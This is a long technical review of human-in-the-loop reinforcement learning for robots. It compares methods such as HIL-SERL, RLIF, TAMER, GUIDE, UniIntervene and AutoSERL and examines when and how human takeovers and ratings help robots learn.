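The intervention rate, the share of time steps under the operator's control, fell to zero as HIL-SERL trained. Under HG-DAgger it did not fall steadily, and the operator had to keep helping. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to trial and error, which teaches the robot how to get back to the route that demonstrations and corrections have shown it. When they mapped the gripper's paths as it learned to insert the card, HIL-SERL's paths gradually formed a funnel that narrowed towards the slot, while HG-DAgger's stayed more spread out. Trial and error also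 prepared the robots for disturbances. When someone forced a gripper open mid-task, the robot picked the part up again and carried on.

To find out how much the human input mattered, the researchers trained three of the skills with less of it.

| Task | No human data | 200 demonstrations, no corrections | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card | 0% | 48% | 100% |
| Car dashboard | 0% | 0% | 100% |
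| Object flipping | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Without any human data, the robot learned nothing. With about ten times the usual number of demonstrations but no corrections, it inserted the card about half the time and never completed the dashboard task. Three other reinforcement-learning methods that started from 200 demonstrations succeeded at most 75 per cent of the time on the card and 18 per cent on the dashboard. Both tasks require the robot to keep adjusting while parts are in contact. Its mistakes in doing so depend on its own behaviour, so a person recording demonstrations cannot easily foresee them.

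Flipping needed no corrections. The robot makes one quick motion, sees the result and refines the motion on the next attempt. In Jenga whipping, the whip moves too fast for anyone to take over usefully in mid-swing, so the researchers gave the robot 30 demonstrations instead of corrections.

Extra demonstrations could not replace corrections on the two contact tasks, but these results do not show that corrections save the person's time. At ten seconds each, 200 demonstrations take a little over half an hour of steering. Correcting the robot requires someone to watch for much of an hour or two, even if they rarely touch the mouse.

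### Learning without a reward

A success classifier suits a task with a clear end, such as putting a card in its slot, but following someone around a car park has no such end. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) presents PVP4Real, which learns such open-ended tasks from human takeovers, without a reward.

At each step of a takeover, the program stores both the person's action and the action that the policy had proposed. It trains the value network towards +1 for the person's action and −1 for the overruled one by reducing

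( Q(s, a_person) − 1 )² + ( Q(s, a_policy) + 1 )²

HG-DAgger does not use overruled actions. A further term spreads action values to other steps, much as HIL-SERL's critic does, with the reward always set to zero. An action that nobody overruled therefore gains value if it leads to a situation where the robot can take a highly rated action. The policy is trained to choose highly rated actions and to copy the person directly. As in HIL-SERL, the program keeps two buffers and samples them equally, but it stores each takeover step in only one of them.

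Peng and colleagues trained a wheeled delivery robot to drive down a corridor using colour and depth images. They also trained it and a four-legged robot to follow a person from about four metres away, using the person's position and size in the camera image. Each training run took about 2,000 steps, or seven minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes including computing time. They then ran each test 20 times, and some of these tests appear below.

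| Test | Behaviour cloning | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor: no obstacles | 25% | 100% |
| Corridor: fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Corridor: a person walking about | 45% | 90% |
| Corridor: a person suddenly steps in front | 60% | 100% |
| Following, wheeled robot: the person stops suddenly | 45% | 85% |
| Following, four-legged robot: the person turns sharply | 0% | 100% |

The cloned policies had about the same amount of human data as PVP4Real but often got stuck in unfamiliar positions, such as facing a wall. PVP4Real managed a sharp turn even though nobody had made one during training, which shows some ability to generalise.

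It is less clear which part of the method produced the gains. Corrections alone might account for much of them. HG-DAgger also collects corrections in situations the robot itself reaches, but the researchers did not test it on these robots. In a driving simulator, where a trained program replaced the person, PVP4Real completed more drives than two other methods that learn from takeovers, and it needed fewer takeovers than its predecessor.

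PVP4Real assumes that the person's action is the best one. Because it uses no reward, it cannot learn that a quick recovery is better than a slow one, so it lacks HIL-SERL's way of outperforming the person. Another algorithm, RLIF, does not assume that the person acts well, and its only reward comes from whether the person steps in.

### How much should a takeover count?

*Toward Human-in-the-loop AI* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes Hug-DRL, a system that varies how much weight the policy gives to copying each human action. The critic compares the person's action with the one the policy would have chosen. If the critic rates the person's action no higher, the policy does not copy it. Otherwise the weight grows exponentially with the difference in ratings. The weight also shrinks over the course of training, as the policy improves. The method is weakest early in training, when human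 guidance is most useful, because the critic has learned little by then.

The agent steered a car in a driving simulator, overtaking other vehicles and avoiding pedestrians, and received a reward for safe and smooth driving. A person took full control by turning the steering wheel more than five degrees and returned control by holding the wheel still for 0.2 seconds. Forty people took part in the experiments.

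Fifteen of them helped agents that could already drive reasonably well. They could step in during 10 episodes, and the agent then trained for 20 more without them. Each person did this with Hug-DRL and two simpler methods. The last column of the table comes from separate agents, which trained for much longer and then drove alone in five new scenes.

| Method | What a takeover trains | Reward with help | Reward after help ended | Success in new scenes |
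|---|---|---|---|---|
| HI-RL | The critic | 1.03 | 0.19 | 76.9% |
| IA-RL | The critic, and the policy with a fixed weight | 1.06 | 0.76 | 65.3% |
| Hug-DRL | The critic, and the policy with a variable weight | 1.02 | 0.92 | 100% |

While people were helping, the three methods earned almost the same reward, because a person's steering corrects the car however the agent learns. The methods differed once the help stopped. HI-RL had trained its critic on the person's actions but had not directly trained its policy to match them, and the agent's driving deteriorated. Rewards after the help ended varied a great deal within each method, so the smaller gap between IA-RL and Hug-DRL could be due to chance.

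An agent trained without takeovers succeeded in 84.6 per cent of the tests in new scenes, more than either of the simpler guided methods. Takeovers can apparently do more harm than good if the agent learns from them badly. But the test was small. The published percentages are consistent with 26 trials per method, in which case Hug-DRL would have succeeded only four more times than the agent trained without takeovers.

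Wu and colleagues also studied how much human attention the agent needs. Ten people helped in at most 30 of every 100 episodes, and later supervised another agent throughout. They controlled the car for 14.9 per cent of steps when helping intermittently and 25.0 per cent when supervising throughout. The agents' rewards did not differ significantly, and people reported a lower workload when they could take breaks.

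Agents trained by people who had practised on the simulator earned an average reward of −0.21, compared with −0.48 for agents trained by people who had not. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that the method requires no special skill from the people who use it. But with ten people in each group, a real difference of that size could easily miss statistical significance, so the evidence is too weak to support their conclusion.

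### Learning from a running score

A person who takes over from the agent must be able to do the task with the controls provided. TAMER learns only from scores, so its trainer needs only to judge how well the agent does the task. Trainers take time to react, so TAMER spreads each score over the agent's recent steps.

Knox and Stone treat the delay between a step and the trainer's score for it as a random quantity with a known distribution. When a score arrives, the program calculates the probability that the trainer meant each recent step and divides the credit in proportion. Steps less than 0.2 seconds old get none, because people cannot react that fast.

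One test of TAMER was Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed to climb one. Each action lasted about 0.15 seconds, and TAMER assumed that the trainer's score was equally likely to arrive at any time from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds after the action it judged. If a score arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit. The step before it gets 25 per cent, and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each. TAMER then corrects its prediction of the trainer's approval for this mixture of steps. If no score arrives, it changes nothing, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

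Unlike HIL-SERL's critic, TAMER does not add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered each action's consequences. This makes learning fast. In Tetris, where actions were slow enough for the trainer to score individually, agents trained by nine people cleared an average of 66 lines in their third game. The best comparable method that learned after every move took about 120 games to reach 50 lines. But methods that searched for a policy without a trainer cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. In Mountain Car, agents trained by 19 people outperformed a well-tuned unaided learner for about five episodes, then performed about as well. The five least successful trainers produced agents somewhat worse than the unaided one.

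GUIDE, which Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, tested with 50 people, collects a score at every step. The trainer moves a mouse up and down a scale while watching, with no need to click. The program adds this rating to the reward from the game:

reward = person's rating + game's reward

An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can then learn from the sum, so the agent still has the game's own goal to work towards if the ratings are imperfect. GUIDE handles delay more simply than TAMER. It shifts every rating back by a fixed time, two seconds for a bowling game and one second for two maze games. The researchers chose these delays after trying the games themselves, so the delays may not suit slower or faster trainers.

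The trainers had no experience with the games or the algorithm. Each guided an agent for ten minutes per game, while a second network learned to predict the trainer's ratings. The network then replaced the trainer for another ten minutes. In the maze games, where the agent had to find treasure or catch an opponent, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 per cent higher than the same algorithm's without a trainer. It also reached the unaided agent's level in half the time. Averaged over all 50 trainers, its success rate was up to 40 percentage points higher than that of a version of TAMER adapted to these games. In bowling, all the methods did about equally well.

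The researchers checked the substitute network's ratings only by looking at examples, so it is unclear how much the network contributed. They used a hand-written reward for exploring and approaching the target as their upper bound, so a person's ratings are most useful when nobody can write such a reward.

Trainers who did better on tests of reaction time and spatial reasoning tended to train better agents. The strength of that link is uncertain because the published correlation coefficient is 7.522, and a correlation cannot exceed 1.

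### Why "bad" does not name a better strategy

Even a perfectly timed score describes only what the agent has just done. Suppose the arm has 20 strategies, only one of them good, and the trainer can recognise the good one at once. Each "bad" rules out only the current strategy. If the arm tries them in random order, the trainer will score between nine and ten strategies "bad" on average before the arm reaches the good one. The first "bad" carries about 0.07 bits of information, while naming the right strategy carries 4.3 bits, nearly 60 times as much.

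In TAMER, disapproval lowers the predicted approval of an action until another action has a higher prediction. The agent then tries that one, so its existing predictions, not the trainer, determine the replacement. This works well when there are few actions. But a robot arm's movement may consist of six numbers, three for direction and three for rotation. Disapproval doesn't indicate which numbers to change or whether to raise or lower them, whereas a trainer who takes control of the arm supplies all six.

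Finer ratings help with small adjustments. If the trainer rates a slightly slower push above a faster one, GUIDE's agent can learn to slow down. But if the card jams on every variation of the tilted approach, an honest trainer will give them all equally low ratings, which won't steer the agent towards coming in from above. The trainer could reward the first sign of a better approach, such as the arm lifting away from the slot, but only once the arm has lifted by chance.

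Scores are still useful where an operator can't take over. In the Jenga task, an operator can't correct the whip in mid-swing but can see afterwards whether the tower is still standing. For tasks like this, a person can demonstrate a strategy beforehand and judge the result, but the agent has to work out the improvements itself.

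## Who notices that a strategy is failing, and when?

A takeover can rescue an attempt only if someone notices in time that it is failing. HIL-SERL leaves this to the operator, who must repeatedly judge whether a robot that has stopped making progress is stuck or about to recover.

### Too early or too late

In a hypothetical example, a robot arm stalls in 40 of 100 attempts to insert a memory card. Left alone, it frees itself within two seconds in 15 of those attempts and fails in the other 25. An operator who takes over immediately saves the 25 but also interrupts the 15, so the arm gets no practice at freeing itself. An operator who waits two seconds steps in only 25 times, but if the card bends during the wait in ten of those attempts, the operator saves only the other 15.

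*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that the timing of human takeovers significantly affected how well training converged, particularly with HIL-SERL. In some uncertain situations, letting the robot explore within safe limits often worked better than helping it frequently. Under the researchers' procedure, the operator lets the robot explore after a severe deviation but steps in early if severe deviations keep happening. After five failed episodes in a row, the operator steers the robot through the entire next episode. The researchers admit that nobody can follow this procedure strictly while operating a robot.

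An agent also learns less from a late takeover. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) give the example of a robot that drifts off its path towards a tree. If the expert steps in just before the crash, the robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path. Delays occurred without any prompting while they were collecting data for simulated driving. The expert sometimes failed to react in time, and sometimes saw a mistake developing but waited to see if the agent would recover. Some takeovers came too late to prevent a crash.

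Their remedy is to ask the expert afterwards roughly how late each takeover was. A stretch of driving that made a slow-reacting expert take over was probably worse than one that an equally or more alert expert let pass. A network learns from many such comparisons to estimate how bad each step is, and the policy learns to avoid bad steps as well as to copy the expert. In simulation, this led to fewer crashes than methods that ignored the delay.

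People seem to respond to a lack of progress more than to single mistakes. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot in 24 training runs, and used a separately trained value function to measure how promising each situation was. The quality of the robot's latest action was almost the same whether or not people stepped in at that moment. Takeovers followed a stretch in which the value had levelled off or fallen. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) also found that people's decisions to correct a robot depended on its earlier movements, and that many corrections came very late.

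### How fast can a person react?

An attentive person can notice an error almost immediately. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022), five people watched a robot make mistakes while a camera recorded their faces. On average, their expressions changed 0.02 seconds before what the researchers judged to be the start of the error, though the standard deviation was 2.2 seconds. An algorithm built to detect errors from those expressions was about six seconds late.

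People need more time to act on what they notice. Most measurements come from research on self-driving cars, where takeover time usually means the time between the car's request for help and the driver's first conscious input, according to the review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025). In the driving simulator study *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy* (2021), reaction times in urgent situations ranged from 0 to 3.3 seconds. A robot arm that makes ten decisions a second would make 33 more in 3.3 seconds, which is about a third of a ten-second attempt. A learning robot usually sends no request for help, so its operator also has to spot the problem.

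The connection can add to the delay. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) found that people driving a robot remotely slowed down and steered less accurately when the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. Operators also need time to adjust after they take control. *ROVE* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots from takeovers, treats this adjustment as a separate stage before the recovery. In one comparison, a robot erased a whiteboard in 65 per cent of trials when its training data marked the recovery as starting after the adjustment. When the data marked it as starting at takeover, success fell to 50 per cent because the robot also learned from the operator's adjusting movements.

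### The cost of watching

Operators of HIL-SERL steer a lot during training. Three recent studies that used it as a baseline, on different sets of tasks, report average intervention rates of 34, 54 and 59 per cent. These rates exclude the time operators spend watching with a hand on the mouse.

Researchers often measure workload with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire about mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and how well people think they performed. In *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026), ten people drilled with a two-armed robot, steering it themselves or letting it do part of the work. Their average workload score was 61.7 when they steered and 32.9 when the robot was partly automatic. *From Canada to Japan* (2025) found that operating a robot remotely involved a low workload overall, but mental demand rose by about 15 per cent in the second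 session. The researchers suggest that longer use could cause fatigue, but the rise was the only significant difference among several comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

Both studies measured the effort of operating a robot, not of waiting for a learning robot to fail. The closest evidence is Wu and colleagues' finding that breaks lowered the workload of people supervising a simulated car.

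### Agents that ask for help

If the agent can tell when it needs help, the person doesn't have to watch all the time. Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, present SPARQ, which tracks a measure of progress such as the distance to the goal or the reward per episode. The agent asks for a corrective action if all three of these conditions hold:

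- Progress has worsened by more than a set amount, or has not improved for a set number of steps.
- The agent has not used up its budget of questions.
- Enough steps have passed since its last question.

SPARQ was tested on a simulated arm that had to pick up a cube, with a program as the helper. "Budget used" is the share of the allowed questions that the agent asked.

| When the agent asks | Success after training | Budget used | Questions per success |
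|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 0 |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% | 1.33 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 0.63 |
| When progress stalls (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% | 0.66 |

SPARQ needed half as many questions as an agent that asked at every step, but so did an agent that asked at random. Muraleedharan and Anamika say the task was so simple that many moments were equally good for asking, and that SPARQ's advantage was that it asked at a steadier rate. The agent that asked at every step needed only 1.33 questions per success, which suggests that most attempts consisted of one or two decisions, so the test shows little about timing within an attempt. Muraleedharan and Anamika recommend waiting for one to two typical episodes without improvement before asking, so SPARQ mainly detects that learning has stalled and may not ask in time to save the current attempt.

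Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, studied a harder version of the problem, which they call Learning to Yield and Request Control. An agent that has mastered its training tasks faces unfamiliar ones, with an expert available for the first time. At every step, a coordination policy decides whether the agent or the expert acts, so it also has to decide when the agent should take control back. Each step by the expert has a cost:

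reward for the step = reward from the task − α × average reward per step

For example, if the expert typically earns 10 points in 50 steps, it averages 0.2 points per step. With α at 0.5, each expert step subtracts 0.1 points, so leaving the whole task to the expert earns 10 − 5, or 5 points, compared with zero when α is 1.

One study compared 23 methods for deciding when an agent should call an expert for help. The 19 test environments included grid puzzles, video games and simulated robot arms, and the experts were programs. Some methods asked for help when the agent's confidence in its action was low, and others when the situation looked unlike the training data. No method came first in more than three environments. Calling the expert at random, with a probability tuned in advance, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments.

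Better timing was possible, though. When Danesh and colleagues trained a coordination policy directly on the test tasks with the expert present, it did substantially better in ten of the 19 environments. These policies usually worked better when given the agent's raw observations than when given only its internal signals. An agent trained only to work alone apparently doesn't develop a clear internal sign that it needs help.

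Agents built on language models have a similar weakness. In *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), leading coding agents solved 75 to 89 per cent of tasks when they had all the necessary information, but only 4 to 24 per cent when they had to notice for themselves that the instructions were unclear. Elfeki and colleagues report that reinforcement learning can close this gap.

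### Measuring a lack of progress

*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned system to detect failing attempts and correct them. The system works alongside HIL-SERL, and a person can still take over.

**Predicting value.** A vision-language model receives the camera image, the instruction and the movement that the robot's policy is about to make. It predicts a numerical summary of the next image and uses that to estimate a value, which should rise from about 0 at the start of a task to 1 at the end. The model is trained on past attempts, with progress labels that rise evenly from the first step to the last in a successful attempt and stay at 0 throughout a failed one. The labels are crude, since time spent fumbling in a successful attempt counts as progress and a good start to a failed one gets no credit. Other parts of the training, which compare the values of successive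 situations, may correct some of this.

**Scoring the risk.** A low value is no reason to step in by itself, because a robot often passes through unpromising positions while it aligns or regrasps an object. The risk score R therefore adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of what the system expects:

R = (1 − V) × [ (ε − ΔV₀) + γ(ε − ΔV₁) + γ²(ε − ΔV₂) + … ]

V is the current value, ΔV₀ is the gain in the latest step, ΔV₁ is the gain in the step before, and so on. ε is the expected gain per step, and γ makes older steps count for less. The factor 1 − V lowers the score when the task is nearly done.

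Suppose the value is 0.4, the expected gain is 0.02 per step, the discount is 0.9 and the window covers five steps. If the value hasn't changed in those five steps, the shortfalls add up to 0.02 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656), or about 0.082. Multiplying by 0.6 gives a score of about 0.05.

| What happened in the last five steps | Current value | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Value rose by 0.02 each step | 0.4 | 0 |
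| No change | 0.4 | 0.049 |
| Value fell by 0.02 each step | 0.4 | 0.098 |
| No change for four steps, then a rise of 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.011 |
| No change | 0.9 | 0.008 |

Deng, Gao and colleagues used an expected gain of 0.005 and a window of eight steps, so a complete stall at a value of 0.4 scores only 0.017. Their published threshold for starting a recovery is equivalent to a score of 0, which, taken literally, would interrupt a robot progressing at exactly the expected rate. In practice, though, a network estimates the score, and the system also trains a trigger on examples of stalls. In two of the attempts they describe, recovery began only when the value reached a low point, at step 13 of 42 with a memory card and step 8 of 95 with a towel.

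**Recovering.** For each task, the system stores 120 to 240 pairs of situations from earlier attempts. Each pair matches a situation with a much more promising one that the robot reached eight or 16 steps later. When the trigger fires, the system finds the pair whose earlier situation is most similar to the current one and takes the later situation as the target. If a card is caught on the edge of the slot, the target might be a card held upright just above the slot. A recovery policy, trained to copy the movements that led from the earlier situation to the later one in such pairs, then produces eight movements towards the target. These movements also go into HIL-SERL's training data.

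### Results on five tasks

Deng, Gao and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with and without the system on a real robot arm. They tested each trained policy in 20 episodes per task and measured the intervention rate over three training runs.

| Task | Success: HIL-SERL | Success: with UniIntervene | Intervention rate: HIL-SERL | Intervention rate: with UniIntervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up an eggplant | 90% | 95% | 28.7% | 10.0% |
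| Inserting a tube | 60% | 70% | 30.2% | 15.8% |
| Inserting a memory card | 85% | 95% | 32.3% | 12.1% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 85% | 90% | 30.5% | 10.9% |
| Folding a towel | 85% | 90% | 49.8% | 24.1% |
| Average | 81% | 88% | 34.3% | 14.6% |

The reported 8.6 per cent improvement in success is relative to HIL-SERL's 81 per cent, so the absolute gain is seven percentage points, or seven more successes in 100 episodes. Two equally good methods would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in five, so this is weak evidence of a better policy. The evidence that the system saves human work is much stronger, because the intervention rate fell by about half or more on every task.

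Success depended on choosing a good target as well as noticing the stall. In a further test on the eggplant and the memory card, removing the remembered targets lowered average success from 95 to 85 per cent, even though the trigger was just as accurate. Making the trigger ignore the recent trend in value also reduced success to 85 per cent, and raised the intervention rate from 11.1 to 16.9 per cent.

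*UniIntervene++*, published in October 2026 by a group that included some of the same researchers, did not reproduce the improvement in success. HIL-SERL and UniIntervene both averaged 83.67 per cent success on five tasks, some of which differed from the earlier ones. The operator's share of control was still much lower with UniIntervene, at 18.8 per cent compared with 54.0. But its intervention rates for the tube and whiteboard tasks are identical to those in the June paper, so the researchers may have reused some of the earlier figures.

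### How much of the operator's job is left?

UniIntervene's trigger and recovery policy stay fixed while the robot learns, so they may no longer suit the robot once it has improved. In UniIntervene++, the second agent keeps learning during training. It either lets the robot's policy act, steers the robot towards a point on a successful demonstration, or runs a task-specific program that plans movements from the estimated positions of objects. A small penalty for each use of the last two options discourages unnecessary help.

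That agent could still keep relying on help that worked early in training and never detect that the policy has improved. The system therefore sets aside periods when the policy must act alone. The robot passes if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far, and after several passes the periods get longer. While the robot learned to move a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent and its success rate from 0 to 88 per cent.

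Average success over the five tasks was 89.67 per cent. People controlled only 0.77 per cent of steps, but people and automatic help together controlled 56 per cent, slightly more than the operator's share under HIL-SERL. A task-specific program therefore did much of the correcting that an operator would otherwise have done during training. When the researchers removed this program, success fell to zero on both tasks they checked.

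*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, July 2026) presents AutoSERL, a system that intervenes using simple distance rules and a single demonstration. If the gripper is more than two centimetres from the relevant stretch of the demonstrated path, the system guides it back, unless that would mean going backwards. If the gripper is near the object and makes almost no progress along the path for 20 steps, the system moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. The system stops intervening altogether once the robot completes an episode with fewer than ten interventions.

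On six tasks, AutoSERL reached 50 successes in 50 test episodes about as fast as HIL-SERL or faster, with one exception. It learned to hang up a correction tape in 25 minutes, compared with 60 for HIL-SERL, and to insert a USB plug in 8 minutes, compared with 6. People still had to label successes, give the demonstration and mark two recovery points on it. When the researchers left AutoSERL's help on while the robot learned to open a drawer, performance peaked after about 19,500 steps and then declined.

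AutoSERL did less well in the UniIntervene++ tests, with a success rate of 73.67 per cent and people in control for 14.3 per cent of steps. In one attempt to move a ring, the gripper closed without grasping it. AutoSERL returned the gripper to the demonstrated path, and it continued without the ring. The distance rules track the gripper's position, which in this case did not show that the gripper was empty.

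In *E2HiL* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the operator both notices that a strategy is failing and corrects it. The method changes only which recorded steps the robot's policy learns from. It estimates how much learning from each step would change the variety of the policy's actions, then skips steps with almost no effect and those with so large an effect that the policy might stop exploring too soon. On six tasks, success rose from 66.7 to 84.2 per cent and the intervention rate fell from 59.4 to 50.0 per cent. Most of the skipped steps came from human takeovers, so some of the operator's work had been of little use for training.

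| System | What notices a failing attempt | What corrects it | Average share of steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2HiL | The operator | The operator | 50.0% |
| UniIntervene | Trend in predicted value | Learned recovery policy, or the operator | 14.6% |
| AutoSERL | Distance from one demonstration | Guidance and replay, or the operator | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene++ | A second agent that learns during training | Demonstrated path or task program, or the operator | 0.77% |

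The tasks differ between studies, so the percentages in the last column are only roughly comparable. They also don't show how long someone had to be present. UniIntervene++ took 131 minutes to learn to move the ring, and people were in control for 0.3 per cent of steps, or about 24 seconds. But they took over mostly to prevent unsafe movements early in training, so someone still had to be ready to stop the robot.

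### Can a machine detect failure as well as a person?

The people Teegavarapu and colleagues studied stepped in when progress stalled, and UniIntervene's risk score responds to much the same thing. A machine could therefore plausibly take over the job of noticing that a strategy is failing, and it wouldn't get tired or distracted.

UniIntervene's trigger has a published F1 score of 0.88 out of 1, which combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of stalls it catches. This score doesn't settle the question. The training examples of stalls come from rules that detect a decline, a plateau or a sudden drop in the system's own value estimates. If the test labels come from the same rules, the score measures how well the trigger agrees with those estimates, and a person might disagree with both the trigger and the estimates.

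The detector also depends on experience that people helped create. It learned from recorded successes and failures, and its recovery memory draws on attempts in which someone intervened. Deng, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a poor value estimate can make the system intervene too early or too late, and that recovery may be unreliable for failures missing from the memory. They add that people remain important for rare or unsafe failures. An image-based failure predictor they tested for comparison did much worse, with an F1 score of 0.33 for the memory card, where a near miss looks almost the same as success, and 0.25 for the towel.

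None of these robot studies had a person and a detector judge the same attempts independently. A comparison from customer service favours people. In a field experiment at Alibaba, described in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), human supervisors stepped into an AI agent's chats earlier than an algorithm flagged them for help. Early intervention was associated with better service, apparently because customers were less upset and workers still thought the chat worth saving. But the supervisors and the algorithm may have picked out different kinds of problem. Danesh and colleagues, however, argue that people find it hard to tell exactly when an agent needs help, because the agent represents the task differently from the way people do. They therefore used a trained policy as their standard instead of human judgment, and did not test how well people would have done.

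People may have the biggest advantage when a strategy is bad but has not yet stalled. A robot arm holding a memory card at a tilt can move steadily closer to the slot until the card jams. A person who knows how the card fits can flag the problem as soon as the card tilts. UniIntervene can do so only if its value estimates already reflect earlier failures of this approach. Otherwise, its risk score stays near zero until the card is stuck.

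## What happens when the direction is wrong?

An operator who takes over because a memory card is tilted may be wrong about the tilt, how to correct it, or whether a tilted approach can work. Wrong direction can ruin the current attempt. In the strategy game, for example, the command "heavy" turned eight wins into eight losses. Wrong direction can do more damage if the agent also learns from it.

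### Three kinds of mistake

In a false alarm, the person sees a failure that isn't there. For example, the card may pause at the edge of the slot just before the arm frees it.

Sometimes the agent really is failing, but the person's remedy is clumsy or harmful. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The driver is right to step in, but a car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment instead of avoiding such situations.

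In a mistaken veto, the person steers the agent away from an unfamiliar strategy that would have worked.

Training data can reveal unnecessary interventions and bad corrections. If the operator steps in at half of the pauses and the arm frees itself in most of the others, the recordings show that pauses are usually harmless. The recordings also include any jams caused by the operator's correction of the card.

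A mistaken veto leaves no such evidence. Suppose the arm finds a way to rock the card in from a tilt, and an operator who has only seen cards go in upright takes over every time. After 100 attempts, the recordings show only how the tilted approach begins. No algorithm can tell from them whether it would work 90 per cent of the time or never, so the operator has to let some attempts finish. Letting one in ten run would produce about ten complete trials, enough to distinguish a 90 per cent success rate from zero.

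Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, came across this mistake in a small version of Pac-Man. They built a simulated adviser from a policy that had learned to win, and expected it to teach better than people, who make errors. But agents advised by ten volunteers did better. The volunteers accepted several good strategies, while the adviser followed only one of the many ways to win and rejected every move that was not part of it. For instance, it rarely approved moves towards the ghost, although that is sometimes the quickest way to the food.

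A learner can outperform a limited teacher. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023) compared ways of learning from teacher programs of different skill that could step in during training. Weaker teachers clearly limited the learner under two existing methods, but with the paper's own method, TS2C, the learner outperformed its teachers. The researchers attribute this partly to a better rule for when the teacher steps in.

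### Learning to avoid takeovers

The main answer to poor remedies is RLIF, short for "reinforcement learning from intervention feedback". It relies on the idea that a mistake is often easier to notice than to correct well, so the agent learns from when the person steps in:

1. The agent acts while the person watches.
2. When the person takes over, the program gives the agent's last step a reward of −1. Every other step gets 0.
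3. The person may steer for a few steps before returning control, and can take over several times in an episode.
4. The program stores all the steps, and an off-policy algorithm trains the policy to collect as few penalties as possible.

Suppose the arm tilts the card at step 20 and the operator takes over after step 30. With a discount factor of 0.99, the −1 penalty for the takeover is worth −0.99¹⁰, or about −0.90, at step 20. An upright approach that needs no help is worth 0, so the agent learns to avoid the tilt even if the operator straightens the card badly. HG-DAgger would train the agent to copy the bad correction. With HIL-SERL, the correction would be evaluated by its result, but this requires a classifier that detects success.

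RLIF gives no reward for completing the task, so an arm that hovers above the slot also earns 0 unless the operator treats hovering as a mistake. The simulated spacecraft that learned to stay away from the ground had the same problem, because its supervisor stepped in only to prevent crashes.

### What the theorem guarantees

To compare RLIF with DAgger, Luo and colleagues separate a person's skill from their judgement. A person may know that a robot is doing badly without being able to do the task well. In their model, the person usually steps in when their own action would be better than the agent's by more than a margin δ, according to their judgement. The learner's shortfall then has these upper limits:

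RLIF: V* − V_learner ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

DAgger: V* − V_learner ≤ (V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

- V* is the total discounted reward of the best possible policy, and V_learner is the learner's.
- V_exp is what the person would earn by doing the task, which measures skill.
- V_ref is what a policy that acted on the person's judgement would earn.
- ε is how often the learner acts differently from the person. For RLIF, it is the larger of that rate and the rate at which the learner differs from the policy behind the person's judgement.
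- γ is the discount factor, so 1/(1 − γ) is 100 when γ is 0.99.

Suppose V* is 80, V_ref is 75 and V_exp is 67. If δ is 0.5 and ε is 0.1, the last term is 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5. RLIF's learner can fall short of V* by at most 5 + 5 = 10, so it earns at least 70. The limit for DAgger is 13 + 5 = 18, which guarantees only 62.

The proof makes three main assumptions. First, the person must, more than half the time, follow the rule for when to step in. Second, the learner must find a policy that is the best at avoiding takeovers, which in practice takes enough data and a good algorithm. Third, neither the person's way of acting nor the policy behind their judgement can itself call for a takeover.

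The last assumption limits what the theorem can explain. According to the proof, the learner ends up within δε/(1 − γ) of both V_exp and V_ref. In the example that is 5 points from each, so skill and judgement can differ by at most 10. The theorem covers people who act somewhat worse than they judge, but it does not explain how an agent could learn an excellent policy from someone who is very bad at the task. Luo and colleagues' conclusion that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger also does not follow from the two limits, because a lower limit on the shortfall does not guarantee a smaller shortfall, and RLIF's ε can be larger.

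### Good judgement, poor skill

The simulations tested much larger differences between skill and judgement. In one task, a two-legged robot had to learn to walk, and programs of varying skill served as the experts. A separate value function determined when the expert stepped in. In the table, 100 is the score of a reference expert.

| Expert's own score | RLIF, takeovers timed by judgement | RLIF, takeovers at random | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
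|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 110 | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 | 57.9 |
| About 70 | 99.7 | 75.6 | 44.8 | 20.5 |
| About 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |

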